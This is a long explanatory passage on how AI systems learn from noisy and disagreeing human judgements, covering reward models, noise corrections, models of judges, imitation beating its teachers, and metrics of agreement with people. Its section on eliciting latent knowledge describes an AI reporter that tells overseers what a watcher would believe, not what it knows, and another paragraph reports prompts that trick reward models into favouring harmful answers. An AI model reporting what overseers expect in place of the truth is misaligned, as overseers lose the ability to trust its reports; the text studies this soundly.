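This happens because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. So an answer with more wins gets a higher score, regardless of which answers it beat. If the developers had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have scored higher than B.

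Raters can exploit this. If the 60 who like brevity pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A comes top.

A Borda count can also fail to reflect how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose that including the information annoys 80 per cent of students, leaving each one point worse off, and leaves each of the rest 20 points better off. The average student gains 3.2 points, but the answer that includes the information loses the comparison by 80 to 20.

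The standard method ranks answers by their average value if the hidden differences behave like the noise it assumes, varying independently and in the same way for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that otherwise no method can always recover the average from such choices. They also point out that averaging can give great weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous, so the average isn't always the right goal.

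Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average value a method can lose in the worst case. The loss depends on β, which measures how reliably each person picks the answer they value more. When β is large and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/β of the best achievable average. Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, reaches that limit. It selects the mix of answers that does best against its strongest rival, so it would choose A in the kettle example. RLHF can fall to about 1/β or lower, and much lower with the penalty for changing the model's behaviour. These figures describe worst cases. Nash learning would still give nothing to the 40 raters who want detail.

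Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without giving the model the criterion each rater had used. Differences between answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined, which indicated that the model lacked information that had affected the raters' choices.

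They also tried prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of these prompts. Learning a distribution of scores did not help by itself, since the harmful answer had the higher average score slightly more often than that. But when the researchers judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its distribution, the harmful answer came out ahead for only 13 to 20 per cent of the prompts, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The distribution is therefore useful for choosing answers cautiously, but it doesn't identify why raters disagree, because hidden context includes a rater's momentary errors.

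### Correcting for reversed choices

Much recent work keeps the single scale and tries to cope with wrong labels. According to *PORT* (2026), studies suggest that 20 to 40 per cent of the choices in commonly used datasets contain errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real noise between 5 and 20 per cent, and gives a correction for a known rate ε of reversed choices:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss as recorded − ε × loss if reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

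On average, this equals the loss the model would have had with the correct labels. The table shows its effect on A's 60 per cent share.

| Assumed share of reversed choices | Corrected share for A | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 66.7% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 40% | 100% | No upper limit |

The last row would be correct if 40 per cent of the choices were slips. But if 40 people firmly want detail, the same correction treats their choices as mistakes and teaches the model that everybody wants brevity. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed error rate, which we cannot work out from the choices alone. At an error rate of 50 per cent the formula fails, because the labels would contain no information.

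Label smoothing responds to the same worry but, as with the mislabelled cats, moves the share towards 50 per cent instead of away from it.

Newer methods estimate the reliability of each choice separately. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a probability that the recorded choice matches the true preference. *PLC-DPO* (2026) classifies each choice as correct, reversed or a tie, and reinforces, reverses or neutralises it accordingly. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, it had the highest average win rate among the noise-tolerant methods compared. However, the classification depends partly on how strongly the model being trained already favours each answer, so the method could reverse a minority's sincere choices because the model has learned to favour the other answers.

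Experiments with artificial errors show that training can still work with a lot of noise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed choices at random in one test and according to the length of the answers in another. Its method did better than earlier noise-tolerant ones in both. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels, and performance still followed the predicted relationship with the amount of data, though less closely. The researchers knew the original labels and created the errors themselves, so these experiments show how to handle reversed choices but can't show how many of people's real disagreements are reversed choices.

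### Taste, slips and missing opinions

Zhang and colleagues studied real disagreements in two collections of about 10,000 and 12,000 comparisons, each comparison judged by three to five raters. Raters' preferences diverged on 39 per cent of comparisons in the first collection and 24 per cent in the second. They read samples of these disagreements and sorted the likely causes into ten types, allowing more than one type for each comparison.

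| Likely cause | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers. A difference in length between two answers can explain why two raters disagreed, but it doesn't show that either rater would make the same choice again.

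They also found that ordinary reward models were about as decisive on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where raters agreed. The researchers measured how well a model could pick out the divisive pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored below 0.5. Models that learned a spread as well as an average were just as accurate about which answer people preferred, and they scored 0.58 and 0.62, which is better but still poor at detecting disagreement.

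Repeated choices suggest that slips and indecision matter too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect that rate if people favoured one answer in each pair 80 per cent of the time and chose afresh each time. The figure is rough because so few people took part, but it is hard to reconcile with nearly all disagreement coming from stable differences in taste.

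*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some raters have no preference to measure. The researchers studied ratings from 0 to 100 instead of choices. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57 per cent to the rater having no real opinion and 32 per cent to the rater forming an opinion on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the percentages don't show how common each cause is overall.

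In a second dataset, about how harmful requests are, the more consistent raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetrical noise, so averaging won't remove its effects. Another possible explanation is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have less room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer who filters out inconsistent raters may also change which requests are judged harmful.

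Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer noise model could account for all this. They reply that developers should treat the causes differently, discarding answers from people with no opinion but rewording questions that people understand in different ways.

### Learning more than one set of preferences

If raters have stable differences, a developer can try to learn several scales. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that a developer cannot identify hidden types of rater from choices between two answers, and needs rankings of three or more. In the kettle example, the two firm groups produce only the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A. Raters with one shared scale and random noise would produce all six rankings, some more often than others.

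*MoPLEx* (2026) uses such rankings to estimate the groups and their preferences together, much as the mixture model did for "sport". But rankings that are too short for the number of groups can still fit more than one set of groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) instead links pairs of choices that the same person made.

When the developer knows who made each choice, the model can treat differences of cut-off and of criterion separately. *PEBS* (2026) handles differences of cut-off by adjusting for how each rater uses the scale, since one rater may give a good answer 70 out of 100 and another may give it 90. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) handles differences of criterion by learning a few shared reward functions and a set of weights for each rater. Suppose answer A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for detail, and answer B the reverse. A rater who gives brevity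 a weight of 0.8 and detail 0.2 values A at 1.6 and B at 0.4, while a rater with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 values them at 0.6 and 1.4. The model can therefore account for the two raters' opposite preferences without treating either one's choice as noise.

Another approach is to record how strong each preference is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds raters' response times to the Bradley-Terry model, on the principle that people choose faster when the difference between the options is large. A population split into two firm groups would then look different from an undecided one, although a cautious person can also be slow to make an easy choice. Developers can also ask raters whether an answer is "slightly" or "much" better, but the replies are only a rough guide. In the three-day experiment, raters preferred the same answer again 59 per cent of the time when they had first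 called it slightly better, and 74 per cent when they had called it much better.

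## Predicting whether an imitator will copy people's mistakes

Any labels or choices a developer trains on will include some mistakes. Whether the imitator repeats them depends largely on whether people make them independently or all make the same ones.

Suppose several judges estimate how many days a repair will take. Each answer is the true number of days, plus a bias b that all the judges share, plus noise that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. Averaging n answers leaves the bias unchanged but divides the variance of independent noise by n, so

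mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

(Squaring also produces a term that multiplies bias by noise, but it averages zero because the noise does.) With a bias of 3 days and a σ of 10 days, the errors are as follows:

| Judges averaged | Part due to bias | Part due to noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

Bias makes up 8 per cent of one judge's squared error but 90 per cent of the squared error of a hundred judges' average. A bias that nobody would notice in one person can therefore be the main source of error in an imitator trained on thousands of people. Correlated noise has a similar effect, because averaging removes only part of it. If the judges' noise has a correlation of 0.3, the average of a hundred judges has a squared error of 39.7, and adding more judges can't bring it below 39.

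With enough examples, an imitator that learns to give the average answer should score close to 9. That is far better than a typical judge's 109, but worse than the 4 scored by a single unbiased judge whose noise has a standard deviation of 2.

### When a model of a judge beats the judge

An imitator can remove noise even if it learns from one person who answers each question only once, because it combines that person's answers to similar questions. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each read 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then imitated each psychologist with the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

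The table shows how well the ratings and the formulas correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| | Ratings | Formulas imitating the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The formula did better than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

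An equation shows where the improvement came from:

accuracy of the formula = G × E

accuracy of the psychologist = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

E is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scores (0.46), and G is how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with it (0.68 on average). S is how closely the psychologist's ratings follow their own formula (0.77), and C measures how useful their departures from it are (0.08). The accuracy of the psychologist's formula is therefore E × G, or 0.31. The psychologist loses 0.07 through inconsistency but regains about 0.05 because some of the departures reflect real insight.

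For the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings, inconsistency lowers accuracy by only 0.04, while useful departures from the formula raise it by 0.05. The formula that imitated the average was therefore slightly less accurate than the average itself. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula mainly removed the useful departures.

The formulas also copied a lot of error. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 when 0.46 was possible, and the formulas closed only about a sixth of that gap. Most of the remaining gap arose because the psychologists gave the test scores the wrong weights, and the formulas reproduced those weights. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that a model of several judges will reproduce any misconception the judges share.

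*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares judges with models of those judges in five studies, and the models did better in all five. Another test in the paper makes this result look less impressive. Dawes and a colleague built formulas with random weights, ensuring only that each piece of information counted in the right direction, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. The numbers are again correlations with the real outcome.

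| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

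Random weights did about as well as weights learned from the judges. So a model that beats a judge may only be applying a rough rule consistently, rather than using hidden expertise it learned from the judge. Dawes thinks people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did. An imitator trained on the severity ratings would have learned nothing about survival, however many ratings it had.

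Later reviews confirm that models of judges usually outperform the judges themselves, though often only slightly. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies and found that the models did better in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, with 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but the figure for experts was too uncertain to rule out no gain. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) found that models had a larger advantage over inconsistent or inexperienced judges, and a smaller one over judges with useful knowledge that a weighted sum could not express.

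The imitators in these studies were simple formulas. A neural network can represent much more complicated patterns, so it should preserve more of an expert's insight, but it can also copy more complicated mistakes.

### Learning from many people at once

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists five ways an AI can outperform people by imitating them. One is removing noise, and another is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so an AI that predicts the most likely answer to a question about water will usually sound like a hydrologist.

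An imitator can also combine what different people know. Suppose every answer is a sum of three unknown numbers, a, b and c, each either added or subtracted. One person has learned that a + b + c = 11 and a − b + c = 5, so they know that b is 3. Another has learned that a + b + c = 11 and a + b − c = 7, so they know that c is 2. Neither person can work out a − b − c, but an imitator trained on both people's answers can if it has the right kind of formula. Since b is 3 and c is 2, a must be 6, and the answer is 1.

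The last two ways are more speculative. An AI trained on astronomers' records might fit a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. And people often recognise a persuasive text or an attractive picture more easily than they can produce one. An AI that learns to predict their reactions can therefore search for something they would like better than anything they could make.

Cunningham also describes cases where imitation makes answers less accurate. If two specialists wrote answers to every question, including those they could only guess at, an imitator would learn roughly the average of their beliefs and do worse than each specialist in their own field. On some subjects, such as astrology, the people who write most may be the least accurate.

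In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of removing noise in chess. They trained small language models to predict the next move in records of games people had played online. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, a second on games by players rated up to 1,300 and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

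A setting called temperature determined whether the models outplayed the people they imitated. At temperature 1, a model that gives a move a 40 per cent probability plays it 40 per cent of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the model almost always plays the move with the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator of a group cannot beat the group's best member at temperature 1, because its expected result is the average of the members' expected results. The proof assumes that every member is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question. Near temperature 0, the imitator in effect takes a majority vote of the group.

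Suppose that players find the right move in a certain position 40 per cent of the time. Their mistakes may be spread equally over six other moves, or they may all fall into the same trap. In the usual version of temperature, which raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results, the imitator finds the right move this often:

| Temperature | Mistakes spread over six moves | Everyone makes the same mistake |
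|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering an imitator's sampling temperature removes scattered mistakes but makes a common one more frequent. If people make the same mistake 60 per cent of the time, an imitator that has learned to match them will make it every time at temperature zero.

In the experiment, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of roughly 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not do better than those players. Most of the benefit of a low temperature came from a small number of positions, as we would expect if weaker players play reasonably well apart from occasional blunders.

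Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1,500 is not just an erratic version of one rated 2,000. The stronger players' moves were indeed less varied, at least in positions common enough to compare. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the study had only three models. The researchers also stress that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

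Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by replacing chess with invented facts, so that they could control what each simulated expert got wrong. In the first experiment, each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0. A correct answer given by only a fifth of the experts can still be the most common one if the wrong answers are varied enough.

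The researchers point out that people's misconceptions are rarely this independent. In a second experiment, they varied how closely experts kept to the subjects they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects. This supports Cunningham's point about specialisation. But the false beliefs again seem to have been random substitutions, so the experiment doesn't directly test what happens when everybody shares a misconception.

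Suppose 99 of every 100 people believe the same falsehood, and the other is an expert who knows the truth. The truth will be the most common answer in the training data only if the expert writes more than 99 times as much about the subject as each of the others. So an imitator may be right about an obscure point of law, which few people except lawyers discuss, but repeat a popular myth about nutrition.

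Developers can lose this protection when they collect labels. People who write online choose their subjects, but a labelling company usually assigns items to whoever is available. If the items are medical questions and few of the labellers are doctors, the other labellers will outvote the doctors unless the developer gives the doctors' answers more weight.

Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could combine facts that no single expert knew, as in the example of a, b and c. It answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a shortcut based on which names and relations tend to occur together. When it had to write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 per cent correctly. Imitators can therefore go beyond what any one person knows, but much less reliably than they remove scattered errors.

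### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A powerful learner can predict some human mistakes, and the usual way of scoring theories gives a better score to a theory that predicts them. One version of the score adds the length of the theory, in bits, to the number of bits needed to record the data using the theory, and the theory with the lowest total is preferred. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, applies the same idea to every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight.

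Suppose people have labelled 10,000 pictures by whether they show a dog. The true rule takes 500 bits to describe, but people get 10 per cent of the pictures wrong. Their errors follow a pattern, perhaps because they mistake certain foxes and wolves for dogs, and describing that pattern takes another 1,000 bits. A learner could adopt any of three theories:

- The true rule plus noise takes 500 bits. It gives each recorded label a probability of 90 per cent if the label is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong. Recording a right label then takes 0.15 bits and a wrong one 3.32, or 0.469 on average, which makes 4,690 bits for all the labels.
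- The true rule plus the pattern of errors takes 1,500 bits and predicts every label, so recording the labels takes no further bits.
- A coin toss takes almost no bits to describe but doesn't help with the labels, which take 10,000 bits.

The second theory wins easily, with 1,500 bits against 5,190 and 10,000. It is also the one that calls foxes dogs.

One proposed remedy is to give more weight to the length of each theory. If we multiply that length by w, the totals become 500w + 4,690 for the true rule plus noise, 1,500w for the theory that learns the errors, and 10,000 for the coin toss.

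| Weight on length | True rule plus noise | Rule plus errors | Coin toss | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,190 | 1,500 | 10,000 | Rule plus errors |
| 4 | 6,690 | 6,000 | 10,000 | Rule plus errors |
| 7 | 8,190 | 10,500 | 10,000 | True rule plus noise |
| 12 | 10,690 | 18,000 | 10,000 | Coin toss |

The true rule scores best when the weight is between about 4.7 and 10.6. Below that range, the learner scores better by also learning the errors, and above it, the penalty on even the true rule is too large. Within the range, the learner treats a predictable bias as noise, which in this case gives the right result.

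The main difficulty is choosing the weight. The right range depends on how long the true rule is and how often people are wrong, which the developer usually doesn't know. The range also changes with the amount of data. With 100,000 pictures and the same error rate, the weight would have to be between about 47 and 106.

No weight would work if the pattern of errors took fewer than about 440 bits to describe, because the theory that includes the pattern would then beat the true rule at every weight low enough for the true rule to beat the coin toss. Many common biases may be that simple. For example, "prefer the longer answer" is much shorter than a description of what makes an answer good. The method is therefore most likely to fail on simple biases that affect many judgements.

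Random errors don't cause this problem. Listing which 1,000 of the 10,000 labels were wrong would take about 4,690 bits, as many as the list would save, and it wouldn't help predict the labels of new pictures.

A critic objected that a learner could avoid the effect of the heavier penalty by adopting a very short theory that amounts to "find the best explanation of the data so far, with the usual weight on length". This theory would incur only a small penalty even at the higher weight, but after enough examples it would begin to predict people's errors.

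The proposal's author accepts this objection when the learner predicts one long sequence and can look back at all the earlier labels. But if the theory has to be a fixed rule that takes one picture at a time and uses fresh random numbers for each, it can't look back at earlier labels, or choose one explanation at random and apply it to every picture. The author found no way round the penalty in this setting, but had no proof that there isn't one. The author also admits choosing an example that suits the proposal, and doubts that the proposal comes close to solving the general problem.

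That caution seems justified, given Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity and McIntyre's similar point about biased intuitions.

### What is true and what people would say

An AI that scores perfectly on people's labels could have learned either to recognise dogs or to predict when people will say "dog". These differ only when people are wrong, and in those cases predicting what people will say fits the labels better.

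In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, described a more worrying version of this, which it called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, everything looks normal to the people watching. But the AI predicts the effects of everything that happens in the vault, so its internal calculations may contain the information that the diamond is gone.

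The developers want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, so they train a part of it, the "reporter", to answer questions. They can check its answers only in situations that people understand. At least two reporters would give the right answers in all of those situations:

| | Ordinary day | Obvious theft | Theft hidden by a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter that uses the AI's information about the diamond | "It's there" | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
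| Reporter that predicts what a person watching would say | "It's there" | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Training can't distinguish a reporter that predicts what people would say from one that translates the AI's internal calculations into human terms, because the two differ only in a situation that people would label wrongly. Better cameras and more careful labellers would help with this theft, but people could still miss others. Preferring simpler reporters may not help either. Predicting what people would say requires a model of people, which may be complicated, but translating the AI's calculations may be even more complicated.

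The wording of a question could also matter. Cunningham imagines an AI that has fitted a pattern in the movements of Venus that no astronomer knows about. It might give the same answer as astronomers if asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but use the pattern to give a better one if asked to complete the sentence "On June 16 Venus was observed to be". Each answer would be a good prediction of what people would write in that context.

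People often learn what a word means without copying their teacher's mistakes. Someone who has learned the word "chair" can ask whether the teacher would call an object a chair, and whether the teacher should. They can answer the second question because they have learned more than a list of examples. They know that chairs are for sitting on, usually at a desk or table, and that most have a back. If the teacher calls a cardboard model a chair, the student can work out that the teacher was fooled.

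Mathematicians used integrals successfully for about two centuries before they could define them rigorously, because they knew many of the properties an integral ought to have. A developer could likewise check labels against related facts, such as whether the object in the picture would hold a person's weight. This could expose some shared mistakes, but only where people know enough about those facts.

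The two reporters may not differ for some fuzzy concepts. If usage alone determines what counts as a sport, an AI that accurately predicts whether informed people would call chess a sport has nothing more to learn about whether it is one.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

Developers may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task in question. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which Zhang and colleagues cite as a related case of a model outperforming its teachers. A small, weak model took the place of the human supervisor:

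1. The researchers trained the weak model on correct labels.
2. The weak model labelled new examples and made some mistakes.
3. They trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included.
4. They compared it with a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels.

The strong model was usually more accurate than its weak supervisor, which it could not have been if it had simply copied the supervisor's answers. It was still less accurate than the copy trained on correct labels. In one test on language tasks, the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, and also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor's. GPT-4 performed at close to the level of GPT-3.5, a model far stronger than the supervisor. The method worked much less well for predicting which chat answers people prefer.

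Larger students also agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to memorise them. The calculation about dogs suggests a reason. A large model has already learned a lot about language before this training starts, so it may need only a few extra bits to specify the correct rule, but many more to specify the weak supervisor's mistakes.

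Human mistakes may be easier to copy than a weak model's. Large language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they have already had to predict people's mistakes as well as what they get right. A weak model's peculiar errors are much rarer in that writing. For this reason, Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people more easily than their strong models imitated a weak one. Their experiment therefore gives good reason to expect strong models to ignore a supervisor's unfamiliar mistakes, but much less reason to expect them to ignore a bias found in most human writing.

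## Evaluating an AI's agreement with people

Developers usually check an AI that imitates human judgements by counting how often its answers match people's. They do the same with AI judges, which grade texts or pictures in place of human raters. The match rate is hard to interpret, because the rate a good model should reach depends on why people disagree.

### What a match rate can mean

Suppose that every item has a correct yes-or-no answer, and that two raters are each right 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

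0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

A model that is always right agrees with either rater 85 per cent of the time. So a model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by making fewer mistakes. A model that made as many independent errors as the raters do would agree with either of them only 74.5 per cent of the time, although it would be a better copy of them.

Shared errors change the ranking. Suppose that a fifth of the items are traps, such as foxes that look like dogs, and that each rater gets a trap wrong 85 per cent of the time. The two raters still agree on 74.5 per cent of all items. A model that has learned to call these foxes dogs agrees with a rater 85 per cent of the time, while a model that is always right scores

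0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71

The perfect model now scores below the human level, and a developer who went by the match rate would reject it.

Now take a borderline item on which people split 70 to 30, with no correct answer. If a share p of people say "yes" and the model says "yes" with probability q, then

chance of agreeing with a random person = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| Model | Agrees with a random person | Overlap with people's answers | Divergence D |
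|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 70% | 0.70 | Infinite |
| Answers in the human proportions | 58% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The model that always gives the majority answer has the higher match rate, although the second model reproduces the human pattern exactly. Two people chosen at random also agree 58 per cent of the time. The first model may be the better choice for a product that has to give one answer, but the second is clearly better for representing the range of opinion. The last two columns use measures, discussed below, that compare whole distributions.

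### Agreement beyond chance

Some agreement is accidental. If 95 per cent of messages are harmless, two raters who label 95 per cent of messages "harmless" at random will agree about 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate we would expect if we shuffled each rater's answers at random among the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

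For the two raters who are right 85 per cent of the time, kappa is 0.49 if "yes" and "no" are equally common. But suppose they are looking for abusive messages, and only 5 per cent are abusive. They still agree 74.5 per cent of the time, but each now answers "not abusive" so often that p_e rises to 0.70 and kappa falls to 0.15, even though the raters are as accurate as before. A developer therefore shouldn't compare kappas from collections with very different proportions of each category.

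Kappa also scores a lack of shared signal as if it were guesswork. Suppose every item in a collection splits people 70 to 30 in favour of "yes", with different dissenters each time. Observed agreement and chance agreement are both 58 per cent, so kappa is zero, even though each person might give the same answers again next month.

### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could get against answers that vary. When a model gives one answer per item and we compare it with a randomly chosen person,

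ceiling = average over items of the largest share of votes

The highest possible agreement is 85 per cent for the two raters and 70 per cent for the borderline item. A score of 68 per cent is therefore close to the best possible on items that split 70 to 30, though it may look poor.

For numerical ratings, developers often use correlations. If r is the correlation between two raters, then a model that predicts the underlying quantity perfectly has a correlation with either rater of

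ceiling = √r

If r is 0.49, the ceiling is 0.7. This formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If both raters prefer long answers, r and the ceiling will rise, even though a model that ignores length may be unable to reach that ceiling.

Too few votes also make the ceiling look higher than it is. Suppose people split evenly on every item and we ask three of them about each. The three will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the majority's average share will be 75 per cent, although the true ceiling is 50 per cent. One remedy is to find the majority answer with some raters and score it against others.

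The ceiling also depends on the information the model has, because lasting differences between people limit only a model that can't distinguish them. In Hampton's experiment with chess, 58 per cent of answers were "no", so a model that gave every student the same answer could match at most 58 per cent of them. But 83 per cent of the students repeated their own earlier answer, so a model given those earlier answers could match 83 per cent of the students by repeating them.

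### Comparing whole distributions

To reward a model for reproducing a split, developers compare its probabilities with people's vote shares. Plank lists several ways to do this, including the divergence D and the correlation between people's uncertainty and the model's. Pavlovic and colleagues use D as in the example of "around 40", with people's vote shares in place of the speaker's beliefs and the model's probabilities in place of the friend's. They prefer D to expected calibration error, a common check on whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies, because that check covers only the model's top category.

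D treats the observed vote shares as the true ones, which is a poor assumption when there are few votes. If people split 70 to 30 on an item, a model that predicts exactly 0.7 should score zero. Its average D will instead be 0.21 with three votes per item and 0.05 with ten. D can still be used to compare two models on the same votes, but a D of 0.2 with three raters per item is not evidence that a model could be improved.

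D is also infinite whenever a model gives no probability to an answer that somebody chose. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, but it can understate disagreement. If 60 per cent of people say "cat" and the model gives "cat" 40 per cent, one minus this divergence (with logarithms to base 2) is 0.97, although the model's top answer is wrong.

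Kurniawan and colleagues proposed scores that are easier to read, based on fuzzy set theory, the mathematics behind Zadeh's degrees of truth. MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* explains that they also borrowed from satellite mapping, where one patch of land may contain water, vegetation and roads at once. Soft accuracy is the overlap between the two distributions:

soft accuracy = Σ min(P_people(k), P_model(k))

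For the cat, the score is 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8. On the item that splits 70 to 30, however, a coin toss scores 0.80 and the majority answer only 0.70, so a model can gain by being vague about every item if most of them are contested.

When several labels can apply to the same item, the shares no longer add up to 1, and the researchers use a soft version of the F1 score. Suppose 80 per cent of people call a comment rude and 50 per cent call it political, while the model gives 0.6 and 0.9. The overlap is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Dividing it by the model's total of 1.5 gives a soft precision of 0.73, which is low because the model overstates how political the comment is. Dividing it by the people's total of 1.3 gives a soft recall of 0.85. The F1 score combines them:

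soft F1 = 2 × 1.1 / (1.5 + 1.3) = 0.79

Kurniawan and colleagues compared six measures and found that soft micro F1 was among the best. It adds up the overlaps and totals over all items before dividing. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) had earlier found that a similar score ranked systems in the same order as D.

Recent AI models match people's vote shares only roughly. Wang and Li compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B with five people's votes on whether each of 3,575 news sentences was factual, opinion or mixed. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was between 0.13 and 0.16 for the models' probabilities, and between 0.26 and 0.30 for their top answers. On comments that people had rated for hate speech, it was between 0.18 and 0.28 for the probabilities and between 0.23 and 0.33 for the top answers. For every model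 on both datasets, the probabilities were closer to people's votes than the top answers were. Part of the remaining divergence must come from the small number of votes, since some comments had only two.

### Testing whether an AI judge can replace a person

None of these measures has an obvious passing mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set one by comparing the AI with individual annotators. Their test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items:

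1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each item, measure how well the AI's answer matches the remaining annotators, and how well the excluded annotator's answer does.
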